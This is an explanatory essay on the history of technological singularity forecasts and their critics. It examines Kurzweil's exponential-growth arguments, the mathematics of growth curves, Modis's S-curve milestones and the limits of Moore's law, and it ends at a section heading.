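# Scientific and Political Scepticism About Singularity Forecasts, and the Intuitive Linear View of Discovery

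## What singularity forecasts claim and who disputes them

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technical change so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before. Forecasters usually give a date and argue either from a growth trend or from the prospect of machines that improve themselves. The idea has a large following among engineers and founders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Many senior scientists and public bodies reject it, mostly because they doubt that the growth behind the forecasts will continue.

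### Where the idea comes from

The American historian Henry Adams made a version of the singularity forecast in 1904. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, generalised it into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and later extended the law to human thought. He expected the curve to rise to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

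Second-hand evidence credits the mathematician John von Neumann with introducing the word "singularity". In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which people could no longer go on living in the way they were used to. The remark was not about thinking machines.

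In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each new machine able to design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out the mathematics. Good's definition doesn't specify how big each improvement would be or how long it would take, and if the improvements shrink quickly enough, there would be no explosion.

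Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made the term "singularity" popular. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, said that the singularity would be caused by the creation of minds with greater-than-human intelligence. He described four ways this could happen: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so, people might become very closely joined to their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Because computer hardware had been improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that existing models of the world would then stop working, and he reported that careful science-fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". He acknowledged that if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most people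 supposed, hardware progress would level off and the runaway might never come.

The best-known forecaster is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a "rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil derived it from the law in the title, which holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially across one technology after another. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes it more personally as a merger of human and machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) presents the full case at book length and devotes a chapter to his critics. Kurzweil puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, and he kept that date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

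There are three claims mixed together in this history:

- Progress accelerates.
- Machines will come to improve themselves, or to build better successors.
- Past a certain point, nobody on this side of it can predict what happens.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. In Ulam's account, von Neumann spoke of acceleration and a break in history, but not of superhuman minds. Good's argument doesn't depend on a historical trend, because a machine able to design its own successor could do so even if technology had stood still for the previous century. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and fast progress without it would only bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbs. Kurzweil relies most heavily on acceleration and partly gives up the claim of unpredictability, since he thinks people today can already say meaningful things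 about life after the singularity.

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policy makers from a London think tank, Amnon Eden found acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in every careful account of a singularity by mid-century. Discontinuity here means a turning point past which the old measures and expectations lose their meaning. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics Eden takes most seriously, accepts acceleration and superintelligence and rejects only discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

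Evidence can weaken one claim without much affecting another. A slowdown in computer chip progress would badly disrupt Kurzweil's trend but barely affect Good's argument. Proof that machines cannot design better machines would seriously weaken Good's argument, though Kurzweil's trend could continue for a while.

### Five kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve, and people use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows fast. In the table below, A is the quantity that is growing (such as computing power per dollar), A₀ is its starting value, t is time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the logarithm is natural.

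| Kind of growth | Rate at which A grows | Value of A at time t | Example for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | A₀ + kt | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Exponential | kA | A₀e^(kt) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Doubly exponential | kA log A | A₀^(e^(kt)) | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 |
| Hyperbolic | kA² | 1/(k(T − t)) | 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | kA(1 − A/K) | K/(1 + ce^(−kt)) | 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9 |

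In the hyperbolic row, T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity, t = 5 in the example. In the logistic row, K is the ceiling, here 100, and c is a constant set by the starting value. Any power of A above 1 also gives hyperbolic growth; the square is the simplest case.

Of these five, only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings. In linear growth each doubling takes longer than the last, and in exponential growth each takes the same time, so neither ever reaches infinity. In the hyperbolic example the first doubling takes 2.5 units of time, the next 1.25, the next 0.625, and so on, and all those intervals add up to 5. Logistic growth can double only a limited number of times because it can't pass its ceiling.

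Doubly exponential growth is the one that misleads people. Its doublings do get shorter and shorter, but not quickly enough. In the example A has doubled a thousand times over by about t = 10 and a million times over by about t = 20. The numbers are absurdly large and still finite, and they stay finite at every later date. Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, looks tame until almost the end: at t = 4 the example has only reached 5, well behind the ordinary exponential, and one unit of time later the formula has no value at all. (Ord shows that a few functions outside this table also reach infinity on a fixed date, such as growth at the rate A(log A)², so hyperbolas are the standard case and not the only one.)

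In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a toy model that shows how self-improving machines could produce a curve like this. It assumes that computing speed initially doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on the same computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and because the intervals keep halving, computing speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

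Ord, who retells Solomonoff's model, doubts that any researcher in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He takes the date when the model reaches infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. A hyperbola could still describe a period of history better than an exponential does, just as an exponential describes the early growth of an island population that later runs out of room.

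Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that from a mathematician's point of view there is no rupture and "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He saw a rupture only for unenhanced humans, who can't keep up. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that growth was doubly exponential, since he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. He thought the record of computing already showed this pattern. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

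This answers the weak objection that singularity forecasters believe in infinite machines, but not the much stronger one that a forecaster who has only early figures can't work out the ceiling from them. The exponential and logistic rows of the table start out almost the same (1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5), and with ordinary measurement error nobody could tell them apart at that stage.

### Who the sceptics are

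"Establishment" here means senior researchers, learned societies, official advisory panels, legislatures and governments. The word is convenient but slightly misleading, because they have never held a single view.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, himself sympathetic to Kurzweil, wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of academic and industrial AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's sort of optimism. But in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and other AI experts signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the world to take such warnings seriously. The statement was not a singularity forecast, but its signatories clearly took the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres attributed the warning to "scientists and experts" as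 if they agreed, when experts were deeply divided. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, testified to the US Congress that policy people tended to treat artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks), as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big technology companies pursued it as a serious goal. The heads of those companies aren't neutral witnesses, and by July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI was saying that the singularity had arrived.

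The sceptics also disagree with each other about what is wrong with the forecasts. The political scientists Fisher and Severini sort them into weak and strong. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology decades ahead but dispute the growth model. Their example is Theodore Modis, whose early work supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis has argued ever since that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

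Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, or think that nearer questions deserve the attention. The economist Daron Acemoglu holds a similar view. He limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and expressed doubt about anything longer. Fisher and Severini also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong sceptics, because their arguments cast doubt on whether anyone could build a non-biological mind, and if nobody can, the growth rate of computing hardly matters.

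"Strong" and "weak" describe how broad a sceptic's doubt is, not how much change they expect. A weak sceptic may confidently predict a plateau, while a strong sceptic may make no prediction at all and so has not ruled out a singularity.

The forecasters are similarly divided. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge and Kurzweil treat the transformation as inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement comes down to beliefs about history that science cannot prove. That seems right for Boden's doubts and for any claim of inevitability, but too strong for the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, because an exponential and an S-curve eventually diverge enough that researchers can tell them apart by measurement.

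How much the forecasts differ depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose three people see the figures 1, 2, 4, 8 and predict the value seven steps later. One keeps doubling and gets 1,024. Another expects the S-curve in the table and gets about 91. The third adds the latest increase, 4, seven times and gets 36. Sceptics say that singularity forecasters, like the first person, keep doubling even though growth has limits. Kurzweil says that even distinguished sceptics, like the third person, extend a straight line without noticing, a mistake he calls the "intuitive linear view".

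## The forecasters' charge that experts think in straight lines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that most long-range forecasts badly underestimate future technology because forecasters take the intuitive linear view, assuming that today's pace will continue. He prefers the "historical exponential view", in which the pace itself keeps multiplying, as he thinks it always has. By 2005 he was calling the linear view the most important failure of forecasters, and he said that almost everyone he met held it, including sophisticated commentators.

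He gives two explanations. One is that a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, it rises by only about 7% in a single year, and a forecaster who ignores the rise will misjudge the coming year's progress by less than 4%. Over fifty years the same forecaster will miss almost nine tenths of the progress, an error that can't be foreseen from one year's experience.

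The other explanation is that people get used to a faster pace and then treat it as normal. Kurzweil says that even those old enough to remember slower decades judge the future by their most recent experience. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he went further and called linear prediction "hard-wired". A person crossing a field who glimpses an animal predicts its path in a straight line, which works well for animals but badly for information technology, because its growth is exponential. Thirty steps of one reach 30, while thirty doublings of one reach about a billion. He offered no experimental evidence that linear prediction is hard-wired, though psychologists have run experiments on how people judge exponential growth.

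The problem is worse when the numbers are small, because the growth is easy to miss. Kurzweil says that during the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 nodes (connected computers) to 80,000 in two years without the general public noticing. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew at the same rate, from 20 million nodes to 80 million in two years.

Kurzweil's second and more pointed complaint about researchers is what he calls "scientist's pessimism". He argues that scientists are so deep in the difficulties of their current problem that they lose sight of where their field is going and forget that they will have much better tools in a few years. Their training encourages this by teaching them to speak cautiously and to avoid speculating beyond the current generation of research. He thinks the habit did little harm when a generation of technology outlasted a human generation, but misleads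 people now that a generation of technology lasts only a few years.

This is the more persuasive half of the charge, because it explains how expertise could make a forecast worse. A specialist, unlike a layperson, knows exactly how long a laboratory procedure takes, and may make a forecast by multiplying today's figure by the size of the job.

Kurzweil accepts that the faster forecast can be wrong. Investors in the Internet bubble of 1997–2000 and in the railway boom of the 1830s expected more than even exponential growth could deliver. He thinks people tend to overestimate short-term progress because they leave out necessary details, and to underestimate long-term progress because they ignore exponential growth.

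### The Nobel laureate and the 2003 conference

Kurzweil's favourite example comes from a debate about nanotechnology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 about molecule-sized machines that copy themselves. A Nobel laureate on the panel, whom Kurzweil doesn't name, dismissed the worry and said that nobody would see such machines "for a hundred years". Kurzweil said this was a reasonable estimate of the work at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years.

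The reply is clever, but it assumes that the laureate arrived at "a hundred years" by estimating how much research was needed and dividing it by today's speed. The laureate might instead have meant "not in any future worth planning for", or might have doubted the chemistry. In either case, there is no quantity of research for Kurzweil to convert. His is the only account of the remark, and it doesn't give the laureate's reasons.

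The other well-known case comes from "The Future of Life", a conference that *Time* magazine held in Monterey, California, in February 2003 to mark fifty years since the discovery of the structure of DNA. The organisers asked every invited speaker what the next fifty years would bring. According to Kurzweil, nearly all of them used the previous fifty years as their model, and only he and Joy properly allowed for exponential growth. James Watson, who had discovered the structure with Francis Crick, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight.

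Kurzweil replied, "Fifty years?" He said researchers had already managed it in mice by blocking the fat insulin receptor gene, which controls how fat cells store fat. Companies were developing drugs for people, and he expected them to be available in five to ten years. That period ended in 2013 without such a drug.

Other accounts describe bolder predictions at the conference. *The Future of Life* (2003), a report on Kurzweil's own website, says the biologist Richard Dawkins predicted complete genomic maps for many thousands of species by 2010. Soon afterwards, he thought, scientists might reconstruct the genome of the "missing link" between humans and chimpanzees and bring the creature back to life. Frederic Golden of *Time* wrote that the event ended on "a note of extravagant promises", in a report that spike66 copied to a mailing list (*time magazine article*, 2003). Some of those promises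 were Kurzweil's. The Kurzweil Library's *DNA's Disciples* (2003) reports that he predicted life spans of 1,000 years. But Dawkins was hardly extending the past in a straight line, so "virtually all" looks like an exaggeration.

### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil gave the laureate a figure of 25 years, and he often adds that the 21st century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. He gives both figures without showing his calculations, so the following is a reconstruction.

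If the pace of progress is one year of progress per calendar year in 2000 and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 by the end of the 2000s, 4 by the end of the 2010s and 8 by the end of the 2020s. When each decade's final pace is applied to the whole decade, the 2000s produce 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress and the 2010s produce 10 × 4 = 40. The first five years of the 2020s produce another 5 × 8 = 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. The whole century produces 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

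Counting this way overstates progress, just as multiplying a car's top speed by the journey time overstates the distance travelled. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the progress after T years is (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. A century of progress then takes about 30 years, and the 21st century yields about 14,800 years of progress.

| Calendar years from 2000 | Progress at a constant pace | Progress with smooth doubling | Progress with each decade at its closing pace |
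|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 67 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 447 | 620 |
| 90 | 90 | 7,372 | 10,220 |
| 100 | 100 | 14,759 | 20,460 |

Kurzweil's other published figures suggest that he did use closing rates. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives about 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100, which matches the last column and not the one beside it. Counting backwards in the same way gives about 20 years of progress for the 20th century (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), the same figure as in the 2005 book, though Kurzweil had put it at 25 in 2001. His claim that the 21st century will bring about a thousand times as much change as the 20th holds under either method, because ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase.

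Kurzweil says in the book that the next 20 years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the 20 after that only seven. These numbers don't fit his doubling claim. Closing rates give ten years and five, and smooth doubling gives about twelve and a half and six and a half. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil's numbers literally, continues the pattern and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". It does if each interval is half the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But that is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. With steady doubling, the third interval is about four and a half years, and the total of the intervals grows without limit, so there is no final date. Bess has found a careless pair of numbers, but his objection doesn't refute the doubling claim.

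*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises a harder objection. Doubling every decade means growth of about 7% a year. If that has always been the rate, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier history combined, and the ten years from 1992 to 2002 would have matched everything people achieved between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. The blogger thinks this can't be right on any reasonable definition of progress.

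Kurzweil's answer to the part about prehistory is that the doubling time itself has been shrinking. Progress would then have doubled much more slowly in the distant past, which leaves more of the total in earlier times. This helps little with the recent past, though. His figure of 20 years for the whole 20th century depends on a doubling every decade from 1900 onwards. At that rate, all the progress made between 1900 and 1920, including the first aeroplane and general relativity, comes to about three weeks at the pace of 2000. It's hard to think of a sensible measure of progress that would give that result.

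### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the pace to keep rising because of his law of accelerating returns. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with better tools bringing each new stage sooner. Investment creates a second feedback, because people put more resources into improving computing as it gets cheaper and more useful. The industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 it had annual revenues of more than a trillion dollars and correspondingly large research budgets.

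In an appendix to the 2005 book Kurzweil turns this into equations. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and a, b and c positive constants. In slightly simplified notation, he makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW.
- Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = bV.

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution, W = W₀e^(abt), grows exponentially. If the resources going into computing also grow exponentially, as e^(ct), then dW/dt = ab·e^(ct)·W, whose solution, W = W₀exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)], grows doubly exponentially.

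The algebra is sound, but the exponential result depends mainly on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge no matter how much people already know. If new knowledge instead gets harder to find in proportion to the existing stock, then dW/dt = bV/W. Since V/W is just a, the right-hand side becomes the constant ab, and knowledge grows in a straight line. Each improvement in computers still helps people to design the next, so a feedback loop of this kind isn't enough to produce exponential growth. Growth also depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which researchers can try to measure.

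Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve. His law holds only if a new paradigm takes over when the old one runs out, so the exponential is a chain of S-curves. In computing he counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers in the 1950s made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they couldn't shrink them further and keep the vacuum, but computers went on getting cheaper and faster because transistors replaced the tubes. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional molecular circuits would take over.

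The chain also explains why he thinks specialists go wrong. A vacuum-tube engineer in 1955 could have been right about the limits of vacuum tubes and still have badly underestimated computers, because other people working on something else developed the replacement. But the law doesn't guarantee that a replacement will arrive, let alone on time. Demand for computing gives people a strong reason to look for one, and their four successes in a row are encouraging, but that is a short record in one industry. Modis also disputes that the curves join up the way Kurzweil says.

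### What counts as progress

People can at least check the chain in computing, because calculations per second per dollar means the same thing for a relay machine and a microchip. Kurzweil has similar measures for other information technologies, such as the cost of reading a letter of DNA or the amount of data people move over the Internet. But his 25-year calculation is about progress in general, which has no such unit, even though his claim that the pace doubles every decade needs one.

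Kurzweil has two substitutes. One is the time a new technology takes to reach a quarter of the population, which was about half a century for the telephone and within a decade for the World Wide Web. The other is a graph of historical milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between milestones get steadily shorter. To answer the suspicion that he picked milestones to fit his argument, he combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend.

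Using fifteen lists deals with the worry that one person chose the events, but everyone who made a list lives at the recent end of the graph. People remember the recent past in more detail, and a compiler who names fewer events the further back he looks will produce gaps between events that shrink toward the present, whether or not anything sped up. The graph also can't show how important each milestone was, and without a measure of importance we can't say that one decade contained twice as much progress as another.

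Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, accused the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, of shortsightedness and blamed the linear view. Dertouzos replied that he accepted the growth in transistors and expected it to continue for a while. But people use the machines, he wrote, and "that's where exponential change stops!" He asked whether word processors running on millions of transistors had helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. He thought nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would come.

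Dertouzos accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but doubted that this carried over into things people care about, so the charge of linear thinking doesn't fit him. Whether it carries over matters a great deal for the date of the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for 2045 and finds that he based it largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt human society.

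### The genome as a test case

Kurzweil's best evidence against the experts is the sequencing of the human genome, where progress could be measured. He says that in 1990 biochemists doubted the genome could be sequenced in the planned fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, and even allowing for reasonable advances, they expected the whole project to take a century or more.

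If the amount sequenced each year doubles, the fraction finished after n years is (2^n − 1)/10,000. This is only 1.3% after seven years but 82% after thirteen, and the job is complete early in the fourteenth. Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2007) nearly the same story for the *Fortune* profile *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*. In that version, the project had done 1% after seven years, critics called it impossible, and seven more doublings finished the job on schedule.

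Kurzweil doesn't mention that the biochemists' estimate of a century wasn't a straight-line projection. At a constant rate of one ten-thousandth a year, sequencing would have taken ten thousand years, so they must have expected it to become about a hundred times faster on average. If its speed had doubled every decade, which is Kurzweil's own figure for technology as a whole, the work would have taken about 95 years. Their estimate was therefore close to what the historical exponential view would have given them. It was wrong because sequencing speed doubled about ten times as often.

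So the case is good evidence for scientist's pessimism but rather poor evidence for the intuitive linear view. The biochemists underrated the tools they were about to get. According to Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, the company Celera, under the biologist Craig Venter, sequenced the genome with a new "shotgun" technique, new algorithms and new automated machines, and published the result in February 2001. An expert who estimated the cost of the work in 1990, based on that year's equipment, would have missed nearly all of these advances.

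The lesson may not extend to open-ended research. The genome had a fixed length, every letter counted the same, and the biochemists already had a slow but working method, so better machines led directly to progress. In open-ended research, nobody knows how much there is to find, one result may matter as much as a thousand others, and often nobody has a method.

In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, Kurzweil compared the effort to work out how the brain functions with the genome project ten years earlier. By his account, the resolution of brain scanning was growing exponentially, doubling every year. But a scan doesn't explain how the brain works, whereas the genome project's goal was the DNA sequence itself.

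His own figures suggest that the difference matters. In the 2005 book he said that researchers had working models of "a couple dozen" of the brain's several hundred regions. Four years later he told the Computer History Museum that they had modelled about 20. These are round numbers, and by 2009 he could also cite simulated slices of the cerebral cortex, which he considered the most important region. Still, the number of modelled regions had hardly changed over four years in which yearly doublings should have made the scans about sixteen times better.

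## The objection that exponential growth does not last

Kurzweil and his critics agree that no single technology grows exponentially forever, but they disagree about whether technology as a whole will reach a limit before the 2040s.

Critics can point to many technologies whose growth levelled off. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which canals, railways and motorways all spread along S-curves. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off too. Half a century after the first powered flight in 1903, airlines were about to buy jets that cruised at around 900 km/h. Airliners still cruise at about that speed, although anyone extending the curve would have expected several times the speed of sound by now. Engineers knew how to build a faster airliner, Concorde, but it cost so much to run that airlines retired it in 2003. The limit was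 economic, so nobody could have found it by studying aerodynamics.

### Why early figures don't reveal the ceiling

The growth rate of an S-curve, relative to its current size, is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N is the current size and K is the ceiling. If something doubles every 12 months at first, then by the time it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen to 0.9r and its doubling time has lengthened to 12/0.9, or about 13 months.

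| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Distance from the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.1 months | 6.6 years before |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 3.2 years before |
| 25% | 16 months | 1.6 years before |
| 50% | 24 months | at it |
| 75% | 48 months | 1.6 years after |
| 90% | 120 months | 3.2 years after |

A forecaster at the 10% mark would have to notice that the doubling time had grown by five or six weeks, and most real measurements of technology are too rough to show that. The slowdown is clear just over three years later, when the doubling time is two years, but by then growth is already at the halfway point.

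Raising the ceiling on exponential growth tenfold delays the levelling off by only about 3.3 doublings, because 3.3 doublings multiply a quantity by ten. At one doubling a year, the delay is about three years and four months. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the levelling off by about ten years.

Yearly doublings from 2005 to 2045 would multiply computing about a trillion times, so a ceiling on growth would rule out the forecast only if it were lower than that. Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book that physics does limit computing but that the limits are very distant. To answer him, a critic needs to estimate the ceiling from an independent source, such as physics, economics or biology.

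### Modis's milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, thinks he has found a limit to exponential growth in the historical record. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) returns to a study he published in 2002. For that study he compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used these data in his 2005 book.

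Modis assumes that all 28 milestones were about equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then proportional to one divided by that time. The industrial revolution, which he dates to 1777, came 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, radio and the aeroplane, so it scores 1/123, or 0.008. That cluster came 50 years before the next, which included nuclear energy and the transistor, so it scores 1/50, or 0.02.

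He then adds up the scores and fits both a logistic and an exponential curve to the total, using each milestone's number instead of its calendar date. On the logistic curve, the 28th milestone sits at 50.1% of the ceiling, almost exactly the midpoint. (Modis dates this milestone to 1990 in one place and 1995 in another.) If he is right, the rate of change has already peaked, and the gaps between milestones will now lengthen roughly as they once shortened.

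| Milestone | Date on the logistic curve | Date on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis says none of the five milestones in the last column has occurred. He sees many smaller advances, but nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

His curve differs from Kurzweil's, though, because it is exponential in the number of the milestone rather than in time. Each gap is a little less than half the one before: about 6.5 years, then 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7. Even infinitely many such gaps add up to only a little over twelve years, so infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2021. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects, so the missing milestones don't refute Kurzweil's date. But they weaken his evidence, because he can't easily use the shrinking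 gaps as support while ignoring what they imply.

The case for the logistic curve is also weak. Modis acknowledges that both curves fit about equally well except at the latest data point, where the exponential is too high. That point is the 45-year gap between the 27th milestone, in 1950, and the 28th, in 1995. His figures imply that the exponential would have put the 28th in about 1979. Kurzweil's graph ends with the personal computer, which went on sale in the 1970s. Choosing that as the 28th milestone would remove most of the evidence for a slowdown.

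The missing milestones are also hard to date. Modis dates a cluster by averaging, so a milestone that includes the human genome, published in 2001, can fall in 1995. A historian writing in 2050 might well put a milestone for AI in the early 2020s, more than a decade later than the exponential curve predicts and about a decade earlier than the logistic one does. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology could together make up the milestone he expects in 2033.

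Modis also argues from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the disorder keeps rising, but the complexity of the pattern rises and then falls, because the separate layers and the final uniform mixture are easy to describe, while the swirls in between are hard to describe. Modis expects the complexity of human affairs to follow the same course. But the coffee cup is a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open system. Even if the comparison holds, it implies only that complexity will peak at some time and gives no reason to place that peak in the 1990s.

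### Moore's law and its data

Computing is a better place to look for a limit, because people can count transistors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. By 2005 he was saying that the trend couldn't continue forever, because transistors were approaching the size of atoms.

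Moore also told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that the singularity would never come. He admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way, and pointed to human abilities other than intellect, such as using one's hands. So his doubt about the singularity didn't rest on his opinion about chips, which was as well informed as anyone's.

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi made a more radical criticism in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), arguing that the popular versions of the law had never fitted the data. Moore had made a claim about manufacturing costs, and other people had extended it to processor speed, the price of computing and even the development of society. Tuomi added that chips had improved under very unusual economic conditions, so the past was becoming a poor guide to future progress.

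In the best-known popular version of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. That is about 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every 25 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion transistors, 36 times the actual number. Tuomi was right to care about the doubling time, because a small error in it grows into a large one over a few decades.

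Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the progress he had seen himself could not have happened if Tuomi were right. As a student at MIT in 1967, he had used a computer that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion a second. If the old machine cost $5 million, computing per dollar had improved by a factor of about ten million in 36 years, doubling roughly every 18 or 19 months.

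That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the growth is an illusion. But it can't show the shape of the growth, because any kind of curve can pass through two points, including one that has already begun to flatten. A slower rate doesn't support the sceptics' objection either, since doubling every 25 months is still exponential growth and only delays the predicted dates. Tuomi's criticism is more damaging to Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because that claim depends on accurate figures for each period.

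### Whether the next technology arrives on time

Kurzweil's main reply to the argument that growth has limits is his chain of S-curves, which Fisher and Severini describe as each steeper than the one before. Total growth stays exponential only if each new curve begins on schedule.

Suppose computing doubles every year and each technology can deliver ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold. A replacement must then be ready every ten years. If one comes five years late, computing falls to 1/32 of the trend level, but if growth then resumes at the old pace, later forecasts, such as one for 2045, slip by only five years. If every replacement comes five years late, ten doublings take fifteen years and the average doubling time rises from 12 months to 18. At that average rate, computing falls to about 1/10,000 of the trend level after forty years.

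Demand helps keep the replacements on schedule, because an industry with a lot of money and a clear target can start looking for a successor long before it needs one. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947, while vacuum tubes were still improving, because the company badly wanted something smaller and more reliable. Chip makers later published joint roadmaps so that their suppliers would have the next generation of equipment ready.

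Even so, the successor may not be the one forecasters expected. Kurzweil predicted molecular circuits for 2019, but in 2026 silicon transistors still do almost all the world's computing. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers began putting many processors on one chip, which helps only with work that can be split into parts. The rapid growth Kurzweil expected has continued in AI, partly because training can be split up this way and partly because companies have spent far more on computing.

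The ceilings that sceptics predict can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis put the ceiling for internet use at about 72% of the population, and use has since passed it. At the time, people went online mostly through computers, and smartphones later brought in many who had never owned one. Smartphones raised the ceiling, as Kurzweil would expect of a new technology, but neither he nor Modis can predict from the curve when such a technology will arrive.

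### AI as a series of S-curves

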